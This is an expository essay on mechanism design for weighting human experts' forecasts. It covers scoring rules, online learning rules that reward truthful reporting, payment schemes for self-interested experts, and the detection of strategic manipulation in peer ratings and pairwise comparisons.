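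Suppose 20 people forecast ten matches, and a single prize goes to whoever has the lowest total quadratic loss. Everyone believes that each favourite has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If they all report 60 per cent, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 5 per cent chance of the prize. If one of them reports 70 per cent on every match while the others still report 60, she wins outright whenever at least seven favourites win, which happens 38 per cent of the time. Her expected loss per match rises from 0.24 to 0.25, but she is more likely to win the prize because it depends only on finishing first.

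Extreme reports become more advantageous as the number of players grows. Suppose 1,000 other players know nothing and toss a coin to decide whether to report 0 or 100 per cent for each match. At least one of them will almost certainly get nine or more matches right, for a total loss of 1 or less. The honest forecaster is the only player who knows anything, but her loss is 1.6 even if every favourite wins, so she has almost no chance of the prize.

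Witkowski et al. designed a contest that removes this incentive by holding a lottery for each match and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A forecaster's chance of winning a match's lottery falls linearly as her loss rises. Winning another lottery can never hurt her, so if she regards the matches as independent, she should maximise her chance in each lottery separately. Under a proper score, she does this by reporting honestly.

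The drawback is that the results depend heavily on luck. With 20 forecasters, someone whose average loss is 0.20 when the field averages 0.25 has a 5.25 per cent chance of winning each lottery, instead of 5 per cent. Over 267 games she can expect about 14 wins, compared with 13.4 for an average forecaster, but chance alone typically moves the count by three or four.

### Experts who plan ahead

The betting-based rule also makes honesty optimal only for an expert who looks no further than the next round. With two experts, her weight *w* changes in each round by η*w*(1 − *w*) times her rival's loss minus her own. If she expects to beat her rival in the next round, extra weight from this round is worth less to her the more she already has. That gives her a slight reason to choose a report that makes her weight depend less on this round's outcome. In the examples Freeman and colleagues examined,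 the gain from such a lie was negligible, but they did not prove that it always is.

Freeman and colleagues also adapted the lottery contest to repeated forecasting, as a rule called ELF-X. Before each new forecast, the organisers run a lottery for every past event and follow the expert who wins the most. The researchers proved that honesty is optimal under ELF-X for experts who care about any future round. They could not prove that its regret vanishes, though the regret per forecast did seem to shrink on the football data. ELF-X did worse on that data than their simpler rule, particularly with many experts. They expected the simpler rule to be the better choice in practice, even when experts plan ahead.

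Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, supplied the missing proof for a modified lottery. For each past event, the organisers pick one expert at random and give her a black mark with probability ½ + ¼ × her loss. They redraw all the marks before each forecast and follow the expert with the fewest. Honesty is then the only optimal policy, whichever future rounds an expert cares about. With *N* experts and *T* forecasts, where *T* is at least *N*, regret grows no faster than √(*TN*) × log *T*.

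The honesty proof assumes that each expert regards the events, and her rivals' reports on them, as independent from one round to the next. Economists who forecast inflation every month would break this assumption, since they can learn something about the next month's figure from the current one. The regret bound also requires that the outcomes and beliefs don't depend on the rule's random choices.

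The rule's performance guarantee is much weaker than the simpler rule's when there are many experts, because it uses only one expert's loss from each event. With 100 experts, the factor √*N* in its bound is 10, whereas the factor √(ln *N*) in the simpler rule's bound is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly honest rule for experts who plan ahead must have a similar disadvantage, but they have no proof.

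A rule that keeps experts nearly honest may have lower regret than one that keeps them fully honest. Sadeghi and Fazel report a result from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) about a standard rule equivalent to Hedge. Under this rule, an expert who cares about all later rounds has no reason to move her report further from her belief than a constant times 1/√*T*, and the regret still grows only like √(*T* ln *K*). Komiyama and colleagues object that this result uses a weaker definition of honesty than theirs, in which an expert has beliefs about the outcomes but none about what her rivals will report. Still, a group with many experts and a long run of forecasts may prefer a small and shrinking amount of shading to a much larger regret.

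### Hearing from one expert at a time

So far the group has heard from every expert before each event, but often it can't afford to. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* gives the example of an agency that pays one forecaster $1,000 to research an event. The others receive nothing and never form a view. Each forecaster wants the agency to choose her for future events, and the agency learns only how well the chosen one did.

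Freeman and colleagues extended their rule to this case by estimating the unobserved losses. If the agency chose a forecaster who had a 10 per cent chance of selection, it multiplies her loss by ten and records zero for everyone else. These estimates are right on average, but a forecaster with a tiny chance of selection could receive an estimated loss large enough to make her next weight negative. To prevent this, the agency must sometimes choose at random, even though this wastes some forecasts on people it knows are poor forecasters. The rule's regret grows like *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for the best rules with honest experts. Over a million forecasts, ignoring constants, the regret would be 10,000 rather than 1,000.

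*On the price of exact truthfulness* proves that no choice of settings can improve this rule's worst-case rate, but leaves open whether a different honest rule could do better. Zimmert and Marinov (2024) found one that does in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*. They noticed that an expert who looks one round ahead will be honest as long as her chance of being selected next falls linearly with her loss, so the rest of the formula can be changed. Slightly shrinking the estimated losses reduces the regret to roughly √(*KT*), about the same as for honest experts.

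Another of their rules needs no estimates. It takes weight from the chosen expert in proportion to her loss and shares that weight among all the experts in proportion to the squares of their weights. A chosen expert's weight can therefore never rise, and it usually falls. She still wants to be accurate, because a smaller loss takes away less of her weight.

So when experts look only one round ahead, their selfishness adds almost nothing to the regret caused by hearing one forecast at a time. For experts who plan further ahead, Komiyama and colleagues propose a rule that chooses experts at random in some rounds and judges them only on those rounds. Its regret is again of order *T*^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and it was the first rule with vanishing regret for such experts in this setting.

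### Choosing a panel

Many groups want to choose several experts at once. They could treat every possible panel as a single expert and apply the betting-based rule, but there are 15,504 ways to choose five people from 20 and more than 75 million ways to choose five from 100.

Sadeghi and Fazel offer two faster methods. One adds random noise to each expert's total past loss and chooses the experts with the lowest noisy totals. The noise blurs the effect of any single report, so an expert gains little by calculating exactly how to overtake a particular rival. Some kinds of noise guarantee that her best report stays close to her belief, but ordinary bell-curve noise does not.

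The other method runs a separate copy of the betting-based rule for each seat on the panel. Each copy scores an expert by what she adds to the experts already chosen. This method makes honesty exactly optimal and also works when the panel needs only one member to be right. But when the goal is a panel with a low average loss, its regret bound is larger than the noise method's by a factor of about the square root of the number of seats.

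Sadeghi and Fazel compared the methods on forecasts of 284 football games from the 2022–23 season, choosing five experts from groups of 20 and of 100, and found similar regret. Since the noise method ensures only approximate honesty, they shifted each report at random within the range the theory allows. That range is wide over a single season, as their formula permits a report to differ from an expert's belief by up to 16 percentage points with 20 experts and 26 points with 100. With 20 experts, the limit would fall to about 2 points over 10,000 forecasts. Random shifts may also understate the harm from misreporting because they partly cancel out, whereas experts with the same incentive might all shift their reports in the same direction.

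### What the theorems take for granted

All of these rules need outcomes to score forecasts. On a question such as the sea level in 2100, they have the same weakness as the classical model, because the forecasts can't be scored in time to change anyone's weight.

The theorems also treat each expert as acting alone. Roughgarden and Schrijvers do prove that honesty maximises a coalition's combined expected weight if experts care about their weight before the organisers divide it by the total. But their proof judges each member's weight by her own belief, and a coalition that pools its weight may judge the total differently. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an event at 20 and 80 per cent. If they report honestly, their quadratic losses add up to 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50 per cent, the total is always 0.5. A firm that owned both forecasters would therefore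 be certain to gain by having them both report 50 per cent, and under the betting-based rule that gain would come out of the other experts' weights. The organisers would also lose the chance to learn which of the two was better.

Finally, the experts must not care what the group decides, because the penalty for a single lie is small. Suppose the levee engineer believes the probability is 40 per cent and has a weight of 0.2, and η is 0.1, which suits five experts and about 160 forecasts. Under the betting-based rule, reporting 100 per cent lowers her expected weight by η*w*(1 − *w*) × 0.6², or about 0.006, which she would hardly notice if she wants the levee rebuilt. A longer run of forecasts calls for a smaller η, which reduces the penalty for each lie further.

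## What if an expert cares about the decision more than about credibility?

Under weighting rules that keep experts honest when they seek influence, an expert who lies risks losing only a little weight. A group could also fine experts for inaccuracy, but the size of the fine it needs depends on the expert's stake in the decision and on how much weight she already has.

As a simple illustration, take an expert with belief *b* and weight *w*. The organisers fine her *c* times the quadratic penalty on her report *p*. She also gains *G* times the pooled probability, perhaps because her firm builds levees and sells more of them when people are worried. Leaving out terms she can't change, her expected payoff is

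*Gwp* − *c*(*p* − *b*)².

This is highest at

*p* = *b* + *wG*/(2*c*).

Her lie moves the linear pool by *w* times its size, so the pooled figure is off by *w*²*G*/(2*c*).

If *G* and *c* are both 1, an expert with a weight of 0.2 overstates her belief by 0.1 and shifts the pool by 0.02. With a weight of 0.5, she overstates it by 0.25 and shifts the pool by 0.125. Her weight is 2.5 times as large but the error is 6.25 times as large, because a higher weight gives her a reason to overstate more and also makes each point of overstatement shift the pool further. To bring the error back to 0.02, the organisers would have to make the fine 6.25 times as large.

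If all the experts have the same stake, the total error is *G*/(2*c*) times the sum of the squared weights, so the error is smallest when the weights are equal. With five experts, the error is 0.1 under equal weights and about 0.16 if one expert has half the weight and the others share the rest equally.

An expert's stake in the decision can also cancel the benefit of weighting by skill. In the earlier example of two honest experts with variances of 1 and 4, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 cut the expected squared error from 1.25 to 0.80. If the better expert has a stake and faces the same kind of fine, equal weights give a lower expected squared error once *G*/(2*c*) exceeds about 1.14. At that point, she would overstate her estimate by 0.91 under the unequal weights, which is less than her typical honest error of 1.

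Many decisions depend on a threshold, and an expert who cares only about crossing it will lie just enough to do so or not at all. If honest reports leave the pool short of the threshold by *d*, she must overstate her belief by *d*/*w*, for an expected loss of *c*(*d*/*w*)². The levee engineer believes 40 per cent and wants the pool above 30. With a weight of 0.2, she has to report just over 80 and expects to lose 0.16*c*. If her weight is 0.4, a report just under 49 is enough, and the expected loss falls to less than 0.008*c*, partly because the higher weight means her honest report already brings the pool closer to 30.

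### Building credibility and spending it

An expert with a stake in the decision can also choose when to lie. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this in his 1985 theory of credibility. A decision maker repeatedly consults an informed adviser, who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones, and learns after each decision whether the advice was true. An enemy has a reason to tell the truth at first, because being trusted gives his later advice more influence. His record looks just like a friend's until a question is important enough for him to lie, and after that she no longer believes him.

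Suppose an expert values her influence over an ordinary question at 1, expects to answer 50 more, and would lose all future influence if she lied. She stays honest until a question worth more than 50 comes up. When she has only five questions left, a question worth more than 5 is enough to make her lie, and on her last question she has no future influence to lose.

This threat works only if the group can recognise a lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to people whose private information is imperfect, such as insiders and market gurus whose announcements move asset prices. Honest gurus are sometimes wrong, so the public can't be sure that a false announcement was a lie. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

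Suppose, for illustration, that honest gurus are right 80 per cent of the time. Opportunists have equally good information but reverse it in a quarter of their announcements, so they are right 65 per cent of the time. The public initially thinks a particular guru is equally likely to be either. One wrong announcement lowers the probability that he is honest from 50 to 36 per cent, and three correct ones then raise it to 52 per cent.

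Probability forecasts are harder still to check. An example can help compare what an expert gains by lying with the weight she later loses. Five engineers forecast a river's level every week and are weighted by the betting-based rule of Freeman and colleagues, with η at 0.1. The most skilled engineer's average quadratic loss is 0.05 lower than the others'. If everyone is honest, her weight grows from 0.2 to 0.5 after about 280 forecasts, or a little over five years.

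The council then asks for the probability that the river will top the levee. All five engineers believe it is 20 per cent, and the council will reinforce the levee if the pool is above 30. The skilled engineer wants the work done, so she reports 41, which brings the pool to 30.5. The lie lowers her expected weight by

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.21² ≈ 0.0011.

Her skill gains her slightly more weight on an average forecast than she loses by lying, so she can expect to regain the lost weight within a week. Even if the loss lasted through 1,000 later questions, she would give up only about as much influence in total as full control of one of them. The lie is worthwhile to her if she cares even slightly more about the levee than about controlling one of those questions.

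If she had tried this at the start, with a weight of 0.2, she would have had to report 71. She would have expected to lose about 0.0042 in weight by lying, or more than five weeks' gains. Her years of accurate forecasting have reduced that expected loss. The organisers could count the levee forecast more heavily, but under this rule an expert can't stake more than her whole weight, so her expected loss could rise at most tenfold, to about 0.011.

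Some laboratory evidence suggests that people with a stake in a decision try to build credibility. In an experiment by Cooper and Hamman, a leader had private information about the return on an investment and could recommend it to followers, though investing often benefited the leader more than them. Leaders sometimes didn't recommend investing even when they could have profited from it, which made followers more likely to take their later recommendations. This restraint can benefit followers while it lasts, but a group can't tell from it how the leader will behave when more is at stake.

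### Compensating an expert for her stake

The organisers can cancel what an expert gains from the decision instead of threatening to reduce her future weight. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier considers the head of a company division who forecasts demand for a product that her division would develop. Another of his examples is a hiring committee member who misstates the chance that a candidate will take a job elsewhere, to help the candidate she prefers.

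Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus her own benefit from whatever decision the group makes. The benefit and the deduction cancel out, so only the score matters to her. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

Suppose a consultant will gain €10,000 if the council reinforces the levee, which it will do if her forecast is above 30 per cent. She believes the probability is 20 per cent, and her fee is €20,000 × (1 − her quadratic penalty). Reporting 31 per cent would lower her expected fee by about €240 and bring her the €10,000. If the council deducts €10,000 from her fee whenever it reinforces the levee, she gains nothing by lying.

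The council must know the size of her stake to do this. If it deducts only €9,000, she still gains €1,000 by getting the levee reinforced, and will lie if her belief is between about 8 and 30 per cent. Raising the fee to €100,000 × (1 − penalty) narrows that range to between 20 and 30 per cent. The remaining lies do less harm, because the council acts at 30 per cent and is nearly indifferent when the true figure is close to that.

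Boutilier proves general limits of this kind. If the organisers know the expert's benefit from each decision and outcome to within a range of width δ, she can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if they always use the same point in each range, such as the middle. They can also save money by making the penalty steep only near the thresholds, because a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision.

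The group doesn't have to reveal its threshold. It can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever benefit the expert gets from its later decision. If it kept the threshold secret but made no such deduction, she would be less tempted to lie, since she couldn't be sure what a given lie would achieve. But some temptation would remain, because she might still have a good idea of where the threshold is.

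She may also refuse to take part if the fee is too small. If the fee were at most €5,000, an expert who expects the council to reinforce the levee without her advice would rather say nothing and keep her €10,000. To be sure she takes part, the organisers must leave her at least as well off as she would be under her favourite decision. This can cost nothing if she and the group always prefer the same decision, but it can cost as much as the decision is worth to her if their interests are directly opposed. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests are close to the group's, or whose stakes are small compared with the group's.

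Consulting several such experts raises the cost further. Boutilier sketches a scheme in which experts take turns revising a shared forecast. In the usual version, each expert pays the previous one, so the organisers pay for only one forecast however many experts take part. When the experts have a stake in the decision, the organisers must add a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts. They may be able to reduce it by consulting those with the largest stakes first.

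### When the advice determines what the group can check

Boutilier assumes that the group will observe the event whatever it decides. That is true of the river's peak, which the council can measure with or without a higher levee. But if an engineer says that a new type of flood wall would fail and the council doesn't build one, nobody will find out whether she was right.

In a model by Camara, an audience later learns more about whether an expert was right when her advice leaves it with more favourable beliefs. An expert who cares only about her reputation can therefore use her advice to avoid scrutiny. In the same model, a better initial reputation can make her less credible.

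*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) looks for payment rules that work when the group can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. In one example, a company asks an expert how likely each of three marketing campaigns is to reach a sales target. If the company always runs the campaign with the highest forecast, no payment rule can make the expert expect more pay from honesty about all three than from any other set of forecasts, because she can change the two lower forecasts without affecting her pay as long as they stay below the highest.

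Chen and Kash prove that the company can give the expert a strict reason to be honest if every campaign has some chance of being chosen. For example, it could run the best-looking campaign 98 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. It then divides the expert's score by the probability of choosing the campaign it ran. A forecast with a 1 per cent chance of being tested counts a hundredfold if the company tests it, so on average all three forecasts matter equally. The drawbacks are that the company must sometimes run a campaign it expects to do worse, and the expert's pay can vary enormously.

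This method doesn't require knowing the expert's interests, but only because Chen and Kash assume she doesn't care which campaign the company runs. If she owns the agency behind one of the campaigns, she again has a reason to lie.

A badly designed payment rule can also give a stake in the decision to someone who had none. Chen and Kash recount an example by Othman and Sandholm in which traders bet on whether each of two projects will succeed, and a firm chooses the project with the higher market estimate. The market estimates are 80 and 30 per cent, but one trader believes the right figures are 80 and 75. If she corrects the second estimate to 75, the firm chooses the first project and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 81, the firm chooses the second project, which is the worse one, and she can expect a profit because 81 is much closer to 75 than 30 is.

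Random choice doesn't automatically solve this problem in a market. Suppose the firm chooses between two projects with probabilities proportional to their forecasts, and the market correctly forecasts 80 and 70 per cent. Under one payment rule that would keep a single expert honest, a trader who agrees with these forecasts expects to earn the most by changing both to 75. The firm then can't tell from the forecasts which project is better.

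### Giving the expert a share in the result

Many groups would refuse to choose an option at random after paying for advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a group that asks an expert to recommend one option and predict its result, then always follows the recommendation.

Scoring experts only on the accuracy of their predictions gives them a reason to recommend the option whose result is easiest to predict. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely results, and another option is certain to fail. Under a quadratic score where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 0.1 for the best option and 1 for the certain failure, so an expert who wants the highest score should recommend the failure.

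Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that makes an honest recommendation optimal for the expert can strictly reward her honesty about only one feature of the chosen option's results, their expected value to the group. It can't also reward her for revealing how risky the option is. Such rules in effect give or sell her shares in the project. A fixed share already gives her a reason to recommend the best option. Selling her further shares at rising prices also reveals what she thinks the project is worth, because she stops buying when the price reaches that value.

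In one simple version, an expert who predicts a value of *m* receives *m* shares for a total price of *m*²/2. If the best option has an expected value of 6, she maximizes her expected profit by recommending it and reporting 6. Her shares are then worth 36 on average and cost 18, for an average profit of 18. Recommending an option with an expected value of 4 would earn her at most 8 on average. The group can scale all the payments down to suit its budget.

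With several experts, the same results imply that the group should ban short selling, since it would let an expert profit from the project's failure. The group also can't simply pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. In general, a rule that strictly rewards honesty must give positive expected pay even to experts whose information turns out to be useless.

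Oesterheld and Conitzer don't include an outside stake in their model, but paying the expert a share of the project's value can limit the damage from one. Suppose a consultant receives a tenth of a project's value and will privately earn €50,000 if the town builds a wall. She will recommend the wall over a better option only if the wall is worse by less than €500,000. To calculate such a limit, the town needs to know only the most she could gain privately. However, it has to measure the project's value in money and give a tenth of it away, which is easier for a company than for a town whose levee is meant to save lives.

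### Slightly distorting the decision

In some cases a group can get honest reports, without paying experts or knowing what they want, by occasionally letting an expert choose the outcome (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2009, *Aggregation of expert opinions*).

Their example is an army commander who wants to attack if the enemy is weak. His field officers have good information about the enemy, but they may prefer not to fight at all. He asks each officer whether the enemy is strong or weak, and which action the officer wants him to take. He usually follows the majority's assessment of the enemy, but with a small probability ε, he picks one officer at random for scrutiny. If that officer's assessment agrees with the majority's, the commander does what the officer wanted. Otherwise, he chooses an action at random.

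An officer who knows the enemy is weak can gain by saying "strong" only if her report tips the majority. When the officers are accurate and honest, her report is very unlikely to do that, because nearly all the others will have said "weak". The lie would also put her in the minority, so if the commander picked her, she would probably lose her chance to choose.

How often the commander must use scrutiny depends on how accurate the officers are. Suppose there are five officers, none of whom ever wants to attack, and the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. If each officer's information is right 99 per cent of the time, honesty is each officer's best policy as long as ε is at least about 0.6 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, ε must be at least 13 per cent, and at 90 per cent accuracy, at least 39 per cent. Scrutiny nearly always ends with the commander holding back, so with ε at 39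 per cent the commander misses almost two in five good opportunities to attack.

A large number of officers can make up for poor information. If each is right only 60 per cent of the time, the commander needs scrutiny in more than 90 per cent of cases with 101 officers, but in less than 1 per cent with 501. As the group grows, each officer's chance of being picked falls, but the chance of changing which side has the majority falls much faster. Gerardi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using a more complicated scheme that allows more than two possible situations and actions.

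The commander doesn't need to know the officers' preferences, because the scheme gives them a reason to report those honestly too. He does need to know how accurate the least accurate officer is, or at least a safe lower limit on that accuracy, to set ε. He must also be willing to do what the chosen officer wants even when the reports indicate that it is a mistake. Gerardi and colleagues suggest that this commitment is more natural in settings like juries, where someone can fix the rule before the evidence arrives, or for a decision maker who uses the scheme repeatedly and has a reputation to protect.

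The scheme resists small conspiracies, since a few officers acting together are also unlikely to tip the majority when information is accurate. But honesty is only one of its equilibria. If every officer says "strong" whatever the evidence, each agrees with the majority, and all may prefer this to telling the truth. Officers also have little reason to put effort into investigating the enemy, because the scheme works by making each report unlikely to matter.

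This makes the scheme hard to combine with unequal weights. If the commander follows a weighted majority and one trusted officer has more than half the weight, that officer's report always decides the assessment. The report therefore always agrees with the majority, and the commander can never catch a lie through scrutiny. The commander could compare the officer's report with the others' reports instead, but the officer would still decide the outcome whenever there was no scrutiny. The commander would then have to use scrutiny much more often to make honesty worthwhile for the officer.

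## Can credibility be judged when no answers are known?

The army commander checks each officer against the majority rather than the truth. Many panels can do no better. If the question is how far the sea will have risen by 2100, the answer will come too late to show which experts to trust, and there may be no calibration questions close enough to the subject. Organisers then have to judge experts by what they can observe now, such as how sure the experts sound, what their colleagues think of them, and whether their answers agree with the group's or with one another. An expert can score better on any of these without knowing more about sea level.

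### Stated confidence

The ideal weights for honest experts depend on their variances, so organisers might ask each expert for a margin of error and weight her by one divided by the square of that margin. If three engineers each give a margin of 10 points, each gets a third of the weight. If one of them says 5 instead, she gets two-thirds. If the other two then halve their margins as well, the weights return to a third each, but the group's estimate now appears twice as precise as it is. Since nobody will check the margins, the engineers can keep halving them.

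Advisers who competed for customers behaved similarly in an experiment by the psychologist Don Moore. According to a 2009 New Scientist report reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers after seeing how confident each adviser was. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and the advisers' answers grew more precise over the rounds. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The increase in precision disappeared when each buyer could only take or leave a single adviser's advice.

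Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, also found that advisers were overconfident even without rivals and that competition made them more so. Their overconfidence helped them sell their advice. This held even when some advisers were better than others.

In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) tested a prediction they drew from Bayarri and DeGroot's model, that an adviser whom the client ignores should overstate her confidence, since she has little influence to lose, while a trusted adviser should hedge. Participants saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that a coin was in a black urn rather than a white one. The participant and a computer-run rival each gave advice on a ten-level scale, from certainly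 black to certainly white. The client, also a computer program, had chosen which of them to follow before they gave their advice. Everyone then saw whether the advice was right.

The roughly 120 participants expressed far more confidence than the evidence justified (by 1.56 standard deviations), and were slightly more overconfident when the client had chosen the rival (a difference of 0.28). They exaggerated most when they had recently done better than the rival but the client ignored them. About a third instead became more cautious when ignored. Some groups received a fixed payment however often the client chose them, so people seem to want influence even when it earns them nothing. Hertz and colleagues found the same pattern in 16 groups of three in which people played every role.

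Those clients could at least see who had been right. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) compared people who could see this with people who couldn't. In the first study, 184 people guessed weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was about 95 or 30 per cent confident, and was either right or wrong about the first five photographs. Participants saw the true weights, and they gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who had been wrong. In the second study, feedback was either unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interest people had in buying data on the adviser's past performance, so overconfidence can go undetected.

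Some of this overconfidence is probably sincere, but Gaertig and Simmons (2023) point to research suggesting that advisers also exaggerate knowingly because they expect to benefit. Those advisers may be partly wrong. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes earlier studies by the same researchers in which people predicting the results of sports games tended to prefer advisers who gave uncertain advice, such as a percentage, though the advice in those studies was always good. An audience may well accept honest probabilities, but a formula that gives more weight to narrower margins will still reward exaggeration.

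### Ratings by colleagues

Experts often know which of their colleagues are good, so a panel could ask them to rate one another. Ratings from better experts should presumably count for more. Each expert divides 100 points among her colleagues, and her own weight is the sum of the shares she receives, each multiplied by the weight of the person who gave it. Because each weight depends on the others, the equations must be solved together, and the solution is an *eigenvector* of the table of ratings. Google's PageRank ranks web pages by a similar method, with links in place of points.

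| Points given by | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 80 |
| B | 20 | – | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | – |

Here A's weight must equal 0.2 times B's weight plus 0.5 times C's. Solving the three equations gives weights of 28 per cent each for A and B and 44 per cent for C.

Now A and B agree to praise each other. If each gives the other 90 points and C only 10, their weights rise to 45 per cent each and C's falls to 9 per cent. If they give each other all 100 points, C's weight is zero. The effect is this large because every point A gives B also makes B's praise of A count for more.

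Acting alone, A can raise her weight from 27.8 to at most 28.6 per cent, by giving all her points to C, who gives more back to her than B does. This limit holds only if the panel bars her from rating herself. If she could give herself all 100 points, she would end up with all the weight, because her colleagues would keep giving her points and she would give them none.

### Separate judges

Mutual praise is harder to arrange if the people who assign the weights are not on the panel. Academic conferences often work this way, with senior researchers judging how much to trust each reviewer. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, studied a model in which experts vote on a yes/no question and judges set their weights. If an expert is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, her ideal weight is

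log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

In one example, three experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, one is right 70 per cent and one 90 per cent. The ideal weights let the best expert decide alone, so the group is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent under a simple majority.

The judge doesn't know these figures. She estimates each expert's accuracy by how often she expects to agree with that expert. A judge who is right only 60 per cent of the time would agree with the best expert on 58 per cent of questions. She therefore gives the best expert far too little weight, but she still ranks the experts correctly, and the group is right 89.8 per cent of the time. A mediocre judge can be almost as useful as a perfect one. In simulations, Abramowitz and colleagues found that adding a second or third judge rarely helped, and that having no judge was sometimes better than risking a poor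 one.

All the judges in the model are honest. A dishonest judge could do far more damage than a poor one, because the formula sets no upper limit on an expert's weight. Suppose three judges' weights are averaged and two of them give the ideal weights. The third claims that one of the 60-per-cent experts is right 99.99 per cent of the time and that all the others are guessing. That expert then outweighs the other four combined, and the group's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent.

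In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) noticed that a single judge could dominate in this way and also examined a version in which each judge's weights must add up to one. In the example, this would cut the favourite's weight to about 40 per cent, which is still the largest on the panel but not enough for her to decide alone.

### Weights from a network

In the model in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, a platform calculates each user's weight from who listens to whom, again using an eigenvector, and no one awards points. Each user wants the consensus to be close to their own opinion but faces a penalty for lying, such as lost reputation or added effort, which grows with the square of the lie's size.

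On a single network, a user with weight *w* and cost *c* has a *manipulability* of

*K* = *w*²/*c*.

If θ is a user's opinion and θ̄ is the consensus under honest reporting, then lying shifts the consensus by

Σ *K*(θ − θ̄)/(1 + Σ *K*),

where the sums run over all users. Users above and below θ̄ pull in opposite directions. If manipulability has nothing to do with opinion, the lies cancel out and the platform gets the honest consensus, even though almost every report is false. The consensus shifts only if the users who can move it cheaply lean to one side.

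Manipulability grows with the square of a user's weight, so merging several networks can reduce it. A user with a weight of 0.2 on one network has a manipulability of 0.04/*c*. If the platform splits the weight equally between two networks where she is equally central and *c* is the same, her weight on each is 0.1 and her total manipulability is 0.02/*c*.

Merging can also make manipulation worse if lying is easier on the new network. In one example, six users hold opinions from −1 to 1.5, and the most extreme user can lie easily, especially on the second network. With the first network alone, lying shifts the consensus by 0.174. The shift falls to 0.143 when the second network gets 22 per cent of the platform's attention, but rises to 0.441 when the second network gets all the attention. Even with a small share of attention, a new network can do harm if it makes an extreme user more central.

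In the model, a user who reports different opinions on different networks is probably far from the consensus and able to move it, so a platform could look for manipulators this way without knowing the truth. The platform could also link users' accounts so that each user has to report the same opinion on every network. This never increases anyone's manipulability, but it can make the total shift larger because opposing lies may no longer offset each other. The results are theoretical, and they measure harm against the honest consensus, which can be wrong.

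### Agreement and consistency

Organisers can also infer credibility from the reports themselves. Abramowitz and Mattei mention estimating an expert's competence from how often she sides with the majority. In 2001, the computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed changing the formula that combines people's preferences so that it penalises attempts to manipulate the result. Any such penalty can also fall on an honest person with strong, unusual preferences.

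Researchers have tested this kind of defence most fully for the *analytic hierarchy process*, or AHP, a popular method for choosing among several options. Each expert compares the options in pairs and rates how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1/9 to 9. The method turns these comparisons into a score for each option, and the group averages the experts' scores.

*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which six experts prefer option 1 to option 2, by 0.369 to 0.307. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who lobby for option 2, and it wins by 0.335 to 0.266. The paper's first defence weights experts by how close their scores are to the group's, with the closest expert getting five times the weight of the furthest. This reduces the two added experts' weights from 12.5 per cent each to about 3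 and 5 per cent, and option 1 wins narrowly, by 0.327 to 0.317.

The second defence is to check each expert's answers for inconsistency. An expert who says that A is twice as good as B, and B three times as good as C, should say that A is six times as good as C. Kułakowski and colleagues expect liars to answer less consistently, particularly if they are short of time and get the questions in random order. In the example, the newcomers are much less consistent than the others, so weighting by consistency gives them about 3 per cent of the weight each, and option 1 wins again.

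Kułakowski and colleagues then simulated 4,000 panels of 20 experts and bribed enough experts on each to make the second-placed option win, usually one to three. On reasonably consistent panels, weighting by closeness restored the original winner in 89 per cent of cases, and weighting by consistency did so in 85 per cent. When every expert was honest, the two methods needlessly changed the ranking in about 8 and 6 per cent of cases respectively. A mixture of the two restored the winner in 88 per cent of cases and changed 5 per cent of honest rankings.

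However, the simulated liars were easy to detect. They rated their favourite nine times better than every other option and the leading option nine times worse than every other option. If the favourite is nine times better than a third option, which is nine times better than the leading option, then the favourite should be 81 times better than the leading option, which the scale doesn't allow.

A more careful liar can pass the consistency test. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (Strada and Kułakowski, 2022) presents two algorithms that change as few comparisons as possible while keeping the answers consistent. In the paper's example, an expert's honest answers rank an option last of four, with a score of 0.06, and have an inconsistency of 0.142, above the usual limit of 0.1. The first algorithm changes three of her six comparisons, which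 moves the option to first place with a score of 0.39 and reduces the inconsistency to 0.045. The second changes four comparisons and reduces it to 0.006. A panel that weighted experts by consistency would therefore give this expert more weight if she lied.

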